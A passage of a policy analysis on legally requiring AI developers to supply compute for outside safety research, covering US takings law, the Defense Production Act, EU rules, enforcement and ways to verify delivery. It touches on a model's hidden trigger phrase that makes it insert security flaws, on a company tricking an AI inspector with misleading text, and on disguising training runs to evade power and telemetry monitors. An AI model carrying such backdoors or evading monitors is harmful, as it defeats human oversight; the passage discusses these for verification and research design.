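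A developer that rents its chips could still claim compensation. In a 1945 case, the government had taken over space in a warehouse that General Motors was renting, and the Supreme Court held that the company's compensation should reflect the market price of a short-term sublease, which could be well above its long-term rent. The same rule could be expensive for a government that took computing time at short notice. But courts don't usually compensate a company for lost profits, so Anthropic probably couldn't claim everything its chips would have earned from paying customers.

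The Court has also approved at least one access law that based prices on cost. From 1996, telephone companies had to lease parts of their networks to rivals, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) based the price on what an efficient modern network would cost to run. The Court upheld this method in 2002, without deciding whether any particular price was too low to be constitutional.

Musser recommends that lawmakers give companies a way to claim compensation without suing in federal court. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court accepted that. Massachusetts had no such procedure when it required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, and a federal appeals court struck down the whole law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. A compute law could have an arbitrator set the hourly price each year. An error in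 the price would then cost the government some money, but it probably wouldn't lead a court to strike down the programme.

### Asking for hours in return for something else

A government could also make access a condition of a contract or subsidy. This is the safest design, because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them. If a state offered cheap land or electricity for a new data centre, it could ask for 0.5% of the machine time in return, provided the company knew the terms before it built anything. But a rich developer might turn down the offer, and the researchers would get nothing.

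A licence is harder for developers to refuse, which makes it more effective but also more open to legal challenge. The United States has no general licence for training or selling frontier models, so Congress would have to create one. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), which examines the constitutional limits on such a system, treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. It also concludes that rules requiring approval may raise procedural due process questions, so a licensing agency should expect to give developers notice and a fair hearing.

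Under *Cedar Point*, a licence condition would have to be related to the purpose of the licence and roughly proportionate to the problem. A requirement to provide compute for safety research on the licensed model should pass easily, but a requirement to provide free compute for climate modelling probably wouldn't, however worthwhile the research.

It is still unclear whether a licence to sell a model counts as a benefit at all. In *Horne* the government argued that growers had accepted the set-aside by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins isn't a special privilege, and distinguished them from Monsanto's pesticides: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A frontier model that could help somebody carry out a cyberattack seems closer to the pesticide. The argument that a licence is a benefit would be much weaker for a small developer whose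 models pose no unusual danger.

### Secrets need separate treatment

Deep access also exposes trade secrets, which can be worth far more than the computing time. Musser writes that AI companies rely heavily on trade secrecy because copyright probably doesn't cover model weights and patents don't suit many of the improvements behind a good model. Owners lose a trade secret completely once it becomes public. For that reason, one judge in *Philip Morris* treated disclosure as an automatic taking, while the other found a taking under the *Penn Central* test.

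Requiring a developer to publish its code might destroy a trade secret, while letting 50 vetted researchers see a model's activations under a confidentiality agreement doesn't. The publication requirement is therefore the part of the AI Futures Project's floor most vulnerable to a Takings Clause challenge, although the group would exempt code that reveals a model's architecture and let staff ask auditors for more redactions.

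In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data, arguing that it threatens trade secrets. According to LawAI, xAI also argues that the law is vague and compels speech, while Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law for now because xAI hadn't shown that it threatened any actual trade secret. xAI has appealed. The decision suggests that requests for general information are fairly safe legally, but a Tier 3 researcher would need much more detail than AB 2013 requires.

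### What the Defense Production Act permits

The President might be able to get some computing time without a new law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets him direct private industry for national defence. Under the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders*, he can make a company fill orders he considers necessary for defence before any others, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary.

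Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government often uses the power to prioritise orders, which would put it ahead of other customers for a service the developer already sells. The power to allocate is much broader on paper but largely untested. Courts might interpret it narrowly, because they are sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from an unclear statute.

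The same distinction would determine which experiments a researcher could run. Suppose the government hired the researcher in the example to study sabotage in code that the military uses. If the developer already sells fine-tuning for that model, the government could order the eighteen runs for her, pay for them and have them done first. Access to activations would be harder to get. By default, a company can reject an order for "a service not performed", and no developer is known to sell that access for its best closed model.

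A version with fewer safeguards falls in between. The government could argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms, while the developer could reply that it had never sold such a version. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government on a similar question. An order to retrain the model would look much more like a demand for a new product and would also raise free-speech questions.

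That question came up in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. No court ruled on what the law allows. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

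The DPA would be a poor basis for a permanent scheme even if the courts read it broadly. It serves defence, which has little to do with a study of how models represent language. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) states that the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. That would be hard to show for 17,700 chip-hours. The Act also leaves the choice of research to the President, who could stop ordering it if he disliked the results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government might use the same powers far more drastically, to bring the most advanced AI development under its own control.

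The main powers may also be about to expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of its text for a stopgap funding bill, moved the end date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If the signed law kept the December 11 date, the powers will lapse within days unless Congress acts. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another short extension of expiring programmes as one of the likelier outcomes.

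A longer renewal could make the Act less useful for claiming cluster time. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to none, would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in declared national, natural or public health emergencies. A few of the Act's provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One covers voluntary agreements with industry, which might give developers a lawful way to run a joint access programme.

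### What happened when cable companies had to share

American law already requires some private companies to reserve capacity for outsiders. Since 1984, cable television systems with 36 to 54 channels have had to set aside 10% of them for programmers that the operator doesn't own, and larger systems 15%, not counting channels already committed under other rules. Congress wanted viewers to have more sources of programming than the cable company would choose for itself. The argument for letting outsiders choose safety experiments is similar.

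Under the law, programmers still had to pay for the channels. At first the operators set the price, and programmers complained that it was too high. In 1992 Congress told the FCC to set a maximum, which the FCC based on what operators earned from their ordinary channels. When the FCC tried to cut that maximum sharply in 2008, a federal appeals court put the new rules on hold, and the agency dropped them in 2019.

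Hardly anyone leased the channels. In 2008 the FCC reported an average of about 0.7 leased channels per system, although a system with 100 channels could have been required to reserve as many as 15. High prices were probably part of the reason, but some programmers may not have had enough to broadcast, or enough viewers to pay for it. Operators could use the empty channels until somebody leased them, so they had little reason to look for programmers. Researchers could easily make just as little use of a compute reserve if the price were too high or the application process too slow.

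In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the reserve violated cable companies' freedom of speech, but the case didn't settle the takings question. Cable companies also have a weaker takings claim than AI developers, because they need local permission to run their wires along public streets. An AI developer that builds on private land hasn't made a comparable bargain.

### Europe's rules on researcher access

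The EU's Digital Services Act already makes large online platforms give data to researchers they didn't choose. A researcher must work for a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show she can keep the data safe and promise to publish her results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is based vets her and sends the platform the request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes.

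This process opened on October 29, 2025, almost three years after the law came into force, because the Commission first had to write the detailed rules. If a compute mandate passed in 2027 and took as long to implement, researchers couldn't apply until 2030.

A separate part of the Act gives researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. The three violations were obstructing researchers' access to public data, misleading blue checkmarks and a poor database of advertisements. X has challenged the decision at the EU's General Court, and no judgment is known. The case shows that the Commission will fine a platform over researcher access, though it doesn't test the newer vetting process.

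Claiming machine time would require a new law, and the developer could challenge that law under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to run a business. Under the Charter, a government must pay fair compensation if it deprives someone of property, but it can regulate how property is used when the general interest requires it. Reserving 0.5% of a cluster's time looks more like regulation than deprivation, since the developer would keep its chips and nearly all of their time. A court would then mainly consider whether the burden was proportionate.

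*Sky Österreich* (2013) is an encouraging precedent for a legislator. Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law let other channels use short extracts in their news programmes and required them to pay Sky only the extra cost of providing access, which in this case was nothing. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule. But Sky bought its rights after the law came in and knew about this limit, so a developer that already owned its chips would have a stronger complaint. Sky could also still broadcast the whole match, whereas a developer would lose every hour of computing time that a researcher used.

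Trade secrets are less of an obstacle in the EU than in the United States. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive doesn't override laws that require disclosure in the public interest. A developer could still insist on safeguards, such as keeping the weights on its own machines.

The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines on developers that refuse it access for its own evaluations under Article 92. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, roughly a hundred times the rental value of a 0.5% reserve. The EU could use these fines to enforce a research duty only if it added that duty to the Act.

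### When a developer refuses

The four main remedies are fines, orders, loss of a licence and a right for the researcher to sue. A fine works only if it costs more than obeying. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips would spend about $20 million a year on a 0.5% reserve, including support staff, so paying a flat fine of $1 million would be cheaper. Criminal penalties can also be too small. Wilfully disobeying an order under the DPA carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and only the prison term would worry a large company's executives.

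Fines also don't help the researcher finish her experiment. An order to provide the missing compute hours would help her more, especially if it also required the developer to keep the model version she needs available.

Revoking a developer's licence would be a severe penalty, but no regulator is likely to shut down a model with hundreds of millions of users because one laboratory received 8,000 hours instead of 17,700. The threat is credible only against a company that keeps refusing access to all researchers. Withdrawing a subsidy or a government contract is a milder penalty that officials might actually use.

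The law could let researchers sue to enforce their own rights, as the cable law does for programmers. A programmer turned away by a cable operator can ask a federal court to order the operator to provide the channel and can also seek damages. In Europe, the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International went to court in Berlin for access to X's public data. It won an interim order in February 2025, shortly before Germany's election, which X contested.

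In the United States, a researcher who sued a developer for withholding compute would have to show a concrete injury, and losing hours that a panel had already awarded her should count. A law could reasonably limit the right to sue to approved researchers and send rejected applicants to the panel's own appeal process, so that developers didn't face a lawsuit from everyone who wanted free compute. Damages would be hard to calculate because nobody knows what an experiment would have found, so the researcher would need a quick court order for the hours instead. She would also need her legal costs if she won, since few university laboratories could afford a long case against a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

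## How could anyone verify that the compute was delivered?

Verifying a compute mandate means checking how much compute the developer has, how much of it went where the law requires, and whether it was useful for safety research. This is easier when the compute goes to outside researchers, because they know how many hours they received. If the developer's own staff use the compute set aside for safety, an auditor has to look for any shortfall.

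Most research on verifying compute is about rival countries that agree to limit AI training but suspect each other of training in secret. Under a mandate, the worry is instead that a developer will claim to have provided computing that never took place. Some tools suit both cases, but several of the best-tested ones would be of little use under a mandate.

### Counting the chips

An auditor needs to know a developer's total compute only if the law requires a percentage of it. A law that required a fixed amount, such as four million accelerator-hours a year, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to raise the amount as clusters grew.

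If the requirement is a percentage of the developer's compute, the auditor could start from an inventory that lists each chip's serial number, location and first day of use, and compare it with suppliers' sales records and the developer's electricity use. Suppose the hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips needs 1.4 kilowatts for each, including servers and cooling. Its sites should then draw about 140 megawatts. If they draw 200, the developer would have to explain the difference. This check is crude because power use varies with the chip and the work, so it might reveal that the inventory omits a building, but not a single rack.

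For rented chips, the cloud provider has its own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that providers calculate each customer's use as follows:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

One of the fine-tuning runs in the hidden-behaviour example uses 41 H100s for a day, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations at an assumed utilisation of 40%. The provider would add up all of a customer's jobs, check the total against the hours it billed, and report twice a year to the US export-control office or accredited auditors. The reports would reveal how much computing each customer does, so the proposal suggests limiting them to large customers in high-risk countries. A compute mandate would need reports only on the developers it covers.

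A developer could also leave a cluster out of its inventory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that developers can rent data centres in other countries to escape checks based on where chips are or where suppliers shipped them. An auditor who could read the company's accounts would probably still find the rent. Buying chips would be harder to hide, since 10,000 H100s would cost $250 million at their early-2025 price.

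A developer would gain little from this fraud if the reserve were small. Hiding 10,000 chips from a 0.5% reserve would save it 50 chips, worth about $1.3 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. Under a 25% floor, it would save 2,500 chips, worth about $66 million a year, and could use the whole hidden cluster for capability research. A large floor therefore requires a much more careful count than a small reserve.

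### Following the hours

A cluster's scheduler is the program that decides which job runs on which chips. It normally logs who submitted each job, how many chips it used, when it started and stopped, and which project account it ran under. An auditor can measure the safety share by adding up the hours logged under the relevant accounts.

A verifier first has to check that the developer's log of computing jobs is complete. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the log covers 66 million, the developer should explain whether the other six million were idle time, repairs or unrecorded jobs. Matching recorded work to total capacity is called compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that a data centre would have to show that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation, and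 that this is hard with most methods.

They suggest making some violations physically impractical. An operator could connect 128 chips to one another with fast links but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer customers' questions, but it couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. This might help enforce the AI Futures Project's minimum share for customers. It needn't interfere with the work of the researcher in the example, whose 41-chip job would fit inside one group.

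The labels in the log could also be false. A manager might charge product work to the safety account, for example, and an auditor can't examine every job. If 2% of the records in that account are mislabelled and she inspects 150 at random, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false label, because the probability that all 150 are correct is 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or just under 5%. A sample of 150 works about as well for a million jobs as for 10,000.

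This calculation assumes that she recognises every false label she sees. If she spots only half of them, her chance falls to about 78%, and she needs about 300 records to get back to 95%. A bigger sample won't help if the dispute is over whether a job counts as safety research.

Three false labels in a sample of 150 would suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to nearly 6%. The sensible response would be a larger audit, at the developer's expense, to estimate the rate more precisely.

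Jobs also vary widely in size, so a developer could hide one training run of a million chip-hours among 10,000 small experiments. A random sample of 150 job records would include that run only 1.5% of the time. The auditor can solve this by sampling chip-hours instead of records. If the account holds 4.4 million chip-hours, the large run makes up 23% of them, and a random sample of 150 would almost certainly include some of it.

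The auditor should choose the sample of jobs herself, after the developer has given her a copy of the log that it can no longer edit. She then needs to see each job's code and results, and perhaps talk to the person who ran it. At two hours per job (a guess), checking 150 jobs would take one auditor less than eight weeks. She would see project names and the size of the developer's training runs, and would have to keep them confidential.

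Compute that goes to outsiders is simpler to check, because the panel that awarded the hours can ask each researcher how many she used and compare her answer with the log. A developer could get around this by having a friendly nonprofit sign for hours it never used, so an auditor should still inspect a few of the outside researchers' jobs.

### Auditors and whistleblowers inside the company

An embedded auditor can watch the scheduler as it runs and ask an engineer about an unusual job the same day. The AI Futures Project would rely mainly on such auditors to enforce its compute shares. They could work for the government or an independent organisation, and would have the same access as a privileged employee.

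This is probably the most reliable way to check how a company uses its compute, but it also exposes the most confidential information. The auditor may see unreleased models, customers' names and the company's plans. IFP describes a possible alternative in which a trusted AI system inspects the sensitive records, gives a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then has its memory wiped. The company could try to trick the AI inspector with misleading text, and IFP expects a constant contest between new tricks and new defences.

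Employees can also report cheating. Moving a large block of hours from safety work to a product would involve cluster engineers and managers, and the safety staff would notice that their jobs had stopped running. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice to verify the share of compute that serves customers, though it would still prefer auditors.

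Whistleblowers may come forward late, though. Anonymous sources revealed, without any audit, that OpenAI had not fulfilled its 20% compute pledge, but only ten months after the company made it. An auditor with access to the scheduler could have noticed the shortfall within weeks.

### Instruments that identify training

A company controls its own logs, so researchers have looked for signals that are harder to fake. Most of this work is about distinguishing training from inference.

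Nvidia's chips already report measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then tried to disguise the training in 20 ways. The software detected 43% to 87% of the training runs that used the hardest disguises, which it had not been trained on.

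These readings reveal nothing about a model's weights or training data, which makes them attractive for clusters that serve customers. But whoever controls the machine's software could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore conclude that the method needs tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings and secure software to interpret them.

An auditor can avoid relying on the company's software by attaching her own sensor to a chip's power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of the current flowing to a single H200 chip, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. The detection rate for the best-disguised training fell to between 48% and 88%, though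 an extra test raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

Attaching a probe to every chip would require physical access and probably a permanent presence on site. The signals might also expose the developer's models. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, so the developer might reasonably object to a very sensitive probe whose recordings leave the building.

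In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method closer to what a mandate needs. He trained a monitor only on declared work, so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 GPU and hid 188 short bursts of training among inference. The monitor caught all of them, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

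The monitor's weak point is the recording of declared work that it learns from. If the operator secretly runs training while the auditor makes that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, on a single chip.

The evidence for whole data centres so far comes from simulations. Large training runs alternate between heavy computing and communication about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for this pattern. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found still failed at least 87% of the time over a full day, and in small tests it required 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well.

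These results are impressive, but they mostly don't help verify compliance with a compute mandate. The instruments can't show whether training served safety research or a product, because a researcher's fine-tuning run and a product team's would look much the same on any of them. They could help catch a developer that used its customer share for secret training.

### Why a power meter can't measure the share

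It might seem that electricity would at least reveal how much computing took place. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, break down the energy a machine uses like this:

E = r<sub>d</sub>C<sub>d</sub> + r<sub>h</sub>C<sub>h</sub> + E<sub>0</sub>

C<sub>d</sub> and C<sub>h</sub> are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r<sub>d</sub> and r<sub>h</sub> are the average energy each kind uses per operation, and E<sub>0</sub> is the energy used by overhead such as cooling. The meter measures only the total energy, E. Suppose an auditor accepts that 100 units of declared work may need up to 150 units of energy, but the company can do that work with 100 units of energy. It can then use the other 50 for hidden work without exceeding the auditor's limit.

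From measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case a power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. In one schedule they constructed, the hidden work came to at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions they considered, the 116% limit fell to 5.9%.

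Even 5.9% is about twelve times a 0.5% reserve. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the declared work took place. That is the main thing to confirm for a mandate, and Kimpson and colleagues note that a power meter can't confirm it alone.

### Taps, attestation and proofs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps that would log random samples of the data going into and out of AI chips. Connecting the taps to individual chips would be very difficult, so they might have to monitor whole servers or larger groups. The data could also be encrypted.

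If a tap recorded readable data, its samples could include customers' prompts. The AI Futures Project also raises this privacy problem and thinks technical measures might reduce it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic so that both sides could check it later. The device is still a schematic design and doesn't address undeclared clusters.

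Attestation, a cryptographic statement of what software a chip is running, could be more useful to researchers. Some recent chips can produce one. Suppose a developer gives the researcher a digital fingerprint of the model's weights when she starts. If the hardware attests to the same fingerprint at every later session, she knows, without seeing the weights, that nobody has swapped the model halfway through her study.

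The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that chips with confidential computing, which hides data while the chip processes it, already allow some checks of this kind. A developer and an evaluator could agree on code, run it on a private model and a private test, and learn only the final result. The board doubts that this protection would hold against every government. A company is a less capable attacker, but it has the chips in its own building.

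Attestation might one day cover a whole cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that issue a receipt for each job. If the receipts added up to the data centre's full capacity, the company could show that it had done no undeclared work, without revealing the details of any job. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about hardware verification between states. The most optimistic expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

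Mathematical methods can sometimes replace special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else, but IFP considers the extra computing this requires unacceptable for now. Rerunning a small random sample of jobs and checking that the results match takes less computing. IFP compares this to a tax audit, which deters cheating without anyone checking every receipt. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on verifying AI compute.

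| Method | What it can check | Readiness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories, sales records, bills | Total compute | Usable now | Suppliers, locations, spending, sometimes cloud customers |
| Scheduler logs and random inspection | Share delivered | Usable now | Project names, size of training runs |
| Researchers' own records | Hours that reached outsiders | Usable now | Very little about the company |
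| Embedded auditors | Total, share, usefulness and purpose | Usable now, if the company or a law grants access | Almost everything, in confidence |
| Chip readings | Training or other work | Tested, but needs protection against false readings | How hard each chip is working, and when |
| External power sensors | Training or other work | Tested on single chips, simulated for whole sites | Little directly, though detailed signals can leak model designs |
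| Network taps | Which data moves where | Mostly designs | Possibly customers' data |
| Attestation | Which software and model ran | Limited version in recent chips | Only what both sides agree to |
| Job receipts and zero-knowledge proofs | Claims about jobs or a whole cluster | Proposed, or too expensive | Almost nothing |

### The right number of useless hours

A developer could deliver every hour it owes and still leave researchers badly served. The easiest way would be to give them old chips. By the figures that Kimpson and colleagues use, an A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit formats common in AI work. Nvidia's specification for the fastest H100 is about 989 trillion, so an A100 delivers about 32% of the peak arithmetic. (Against the slower H100 that plugs into an ordinary server, the figure is about 41%.)

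If the researcher received her 17,700 hours on A100s, she would get about as much arithmetic as 5,600 hours on the fastest H100s. If arithmetic were the bottleneck, each one-day run would take more than three days, and the full set would need about 56,000 hours. Her Tier 2 allocation in the illustrative schedule is 25,000 hours, so she would run out before she was halfway through, although the developer's records would show that it had given her everything it owed.

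Interruptions can do similar damage. Developers like to run low-priority jobs on spare chips and interrupt them when customers need the machines. If the researcher is interrupted every six hours and has to repeat two hours of work each time, she gets four useful hours out of every six. Her eighteen runs then use 26,550 hours instead of 17,700, so they also exceed her allocation.

A mandate could set service standards to prevent this. The numbers in the table below are only examples.

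| Problem | Possible standard | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Old chips | Count in operations, or convert hours to H100 hours, with minimum memory and network speed | Run a test job that takes a known time |
| Interruptible slots | At least 72 hours without interruption, and no charge for lost work | Scheduler log |
| Outdated models | The newest released version within 30 days, plus a fixed copy of any version under study | Attestation, or comparison with the public product |
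| Slow approval | A decision in 20 business days and a working account 10 days later | Dates on applications |
| Hours that all arrive in December | A minimum for each quarter | Quarterly totals |
| No help when a job fails | A reply from an engineer in two business days | Support messages |

The test job would be an effective check that uses few resources. If a fine-tuning task takes an hour on the promised chips and more than three hours on the researcher's account, the developer has probably supplied something slower. A developer could recognise the test and give it special treatment, so auditors should also check how fast researchers' ordinary jobs run.

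Some standards conflict. Uninterrupted blocks of time are harder to schedule, so researchers may wait longer for them. A researcher sending a million prompts may prefer to start today and accept interruptions. Researchers could choose between guaranteed hours and a larger number of interruptible ones, as cloud customers often can.

The fairest penalty for poor service would be not to count it toward the compute a developer owes. If an hour on an interruptible A100 doesn't meet the standard, the developer would still owe an hour that does. The panel could also publish each company's average waiting time and the share of jobs that finished, so researchers could avoid the worst hosts.

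### Publishing the research instead of judging it

Someone also has to check that the compute went to safety research. This is fairly easy for outside researchers, because the panel can compare what they did with the proposal it approved. If a researcher is secretly training a model for her own startup, the size of her jobs should reveal it.

To verify compute for a developer's own staff, the AI Futures Project would rely mainly on its rule that companies publish their safety research. An auditor could pick 150 jobs from the safety account and check whether the company had published the results of each one, without having to decide whether the job was really about safety.

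Independent auditors with full access to the original records would decide requests for extra redactions case by case. They would be instructed to make sure that the company published any capability progress. For example, if the company's staff found that a new way of monitoring a model also made it 10% cheaper to train, the auditors might let them remove details of the company's own network design, but not the discovery about cost.

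The rule discourages capability research on safety compute because rivals would get the results too. But the proposal doesn't set a deadline for publication, so a company could wait a year and profit from a better training method first. Some discoveries may also be worth little to rivals, for example if they depend on data that only one company has. A deadline of a few months would shorten the delay, but it wouldn't help with discoveries that only one company can use.

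Immediate publication isn't always wise. If the researcher's suspicion proved correct, a paper naming the phrase that makes the model insert security flaws would help criminals until the developer fixed the model. A short delay for security problems seems reasonable, as long as an auditor approves it.

The rule's most serious weakness, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges, is that a company may keep its production code out of these experiments. Its staff might then study hidden behaviours with last year's training methods and publish excellent papers about models no longer in use. The company would have obeyed the rule, but the public would still not know whether its current product was safe. Allowing more redactions would encourage companies to use their production code, but would also make it easier to hide capability research.

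### Asking auditors to decide what counts

Alternatively, auditors could classify the research, as in the other version of the floor that the AI Futures Project considered. The regulator would then adjust the floor to account for the capability gains the auditors estimated.

Under this system, staff could study the company's newest models with its real code, because nothing would have to leave the building. The system would also suit research that would be dangerous to publish, such as tests of how much a model knows about biological weapons.

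But the auditors would have to make the judgements that the publication rule avoids. Two auditors could reasonably classify the same project differently, and estimating the project's future value to the company would be even harder.

A law could combine the two approaches by making publication the normal rule and having auditors classify only the work that a company had good reason to keep private. The law could cap this private work at, say, a fifth of the safety share. This would leave some room for experiments on production code and keep the number of difficult judgements manageable.

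### Would embedded auditors be enough?

The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules, with attestation and zero-knowledge proofs as useful extras. IFP suggests that domestic enforcement may already be feasible without new technology, because the government can threaten legal action.

A government can credibly check at least the number of compute hours a domestic company delivered, because it can demand records, question staff under oath and punish anyone who lies. Rival countries need sensors and special chips because they can't do that to each other. A company that falsified its compute records would have to keep its engineers quiet and its accounts consistent for years, and it would gain very little if the reserve it had to provide was small.

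The claim is less convincing when auditors have to judge a project's purpose. An auditor inside the company can see exactly what a project did and still not know whether it counts as safety research, so the publication rule would be valuable even with excellent auditors.

Verification would also require giving auditors their own continuous copy of the scheduler log, permission to open any job, and freedom to speak to the people who ran it. The embedded pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic haven't tested this, because none of the outside teams is known to be checking how the company divides its compute. In a small pilot of this kind of audit, two auditors could follow a 0.5% reserve at one company for six months, inspect 150 jobs each quarter, and report how many hours reached researchers on chips they could use.
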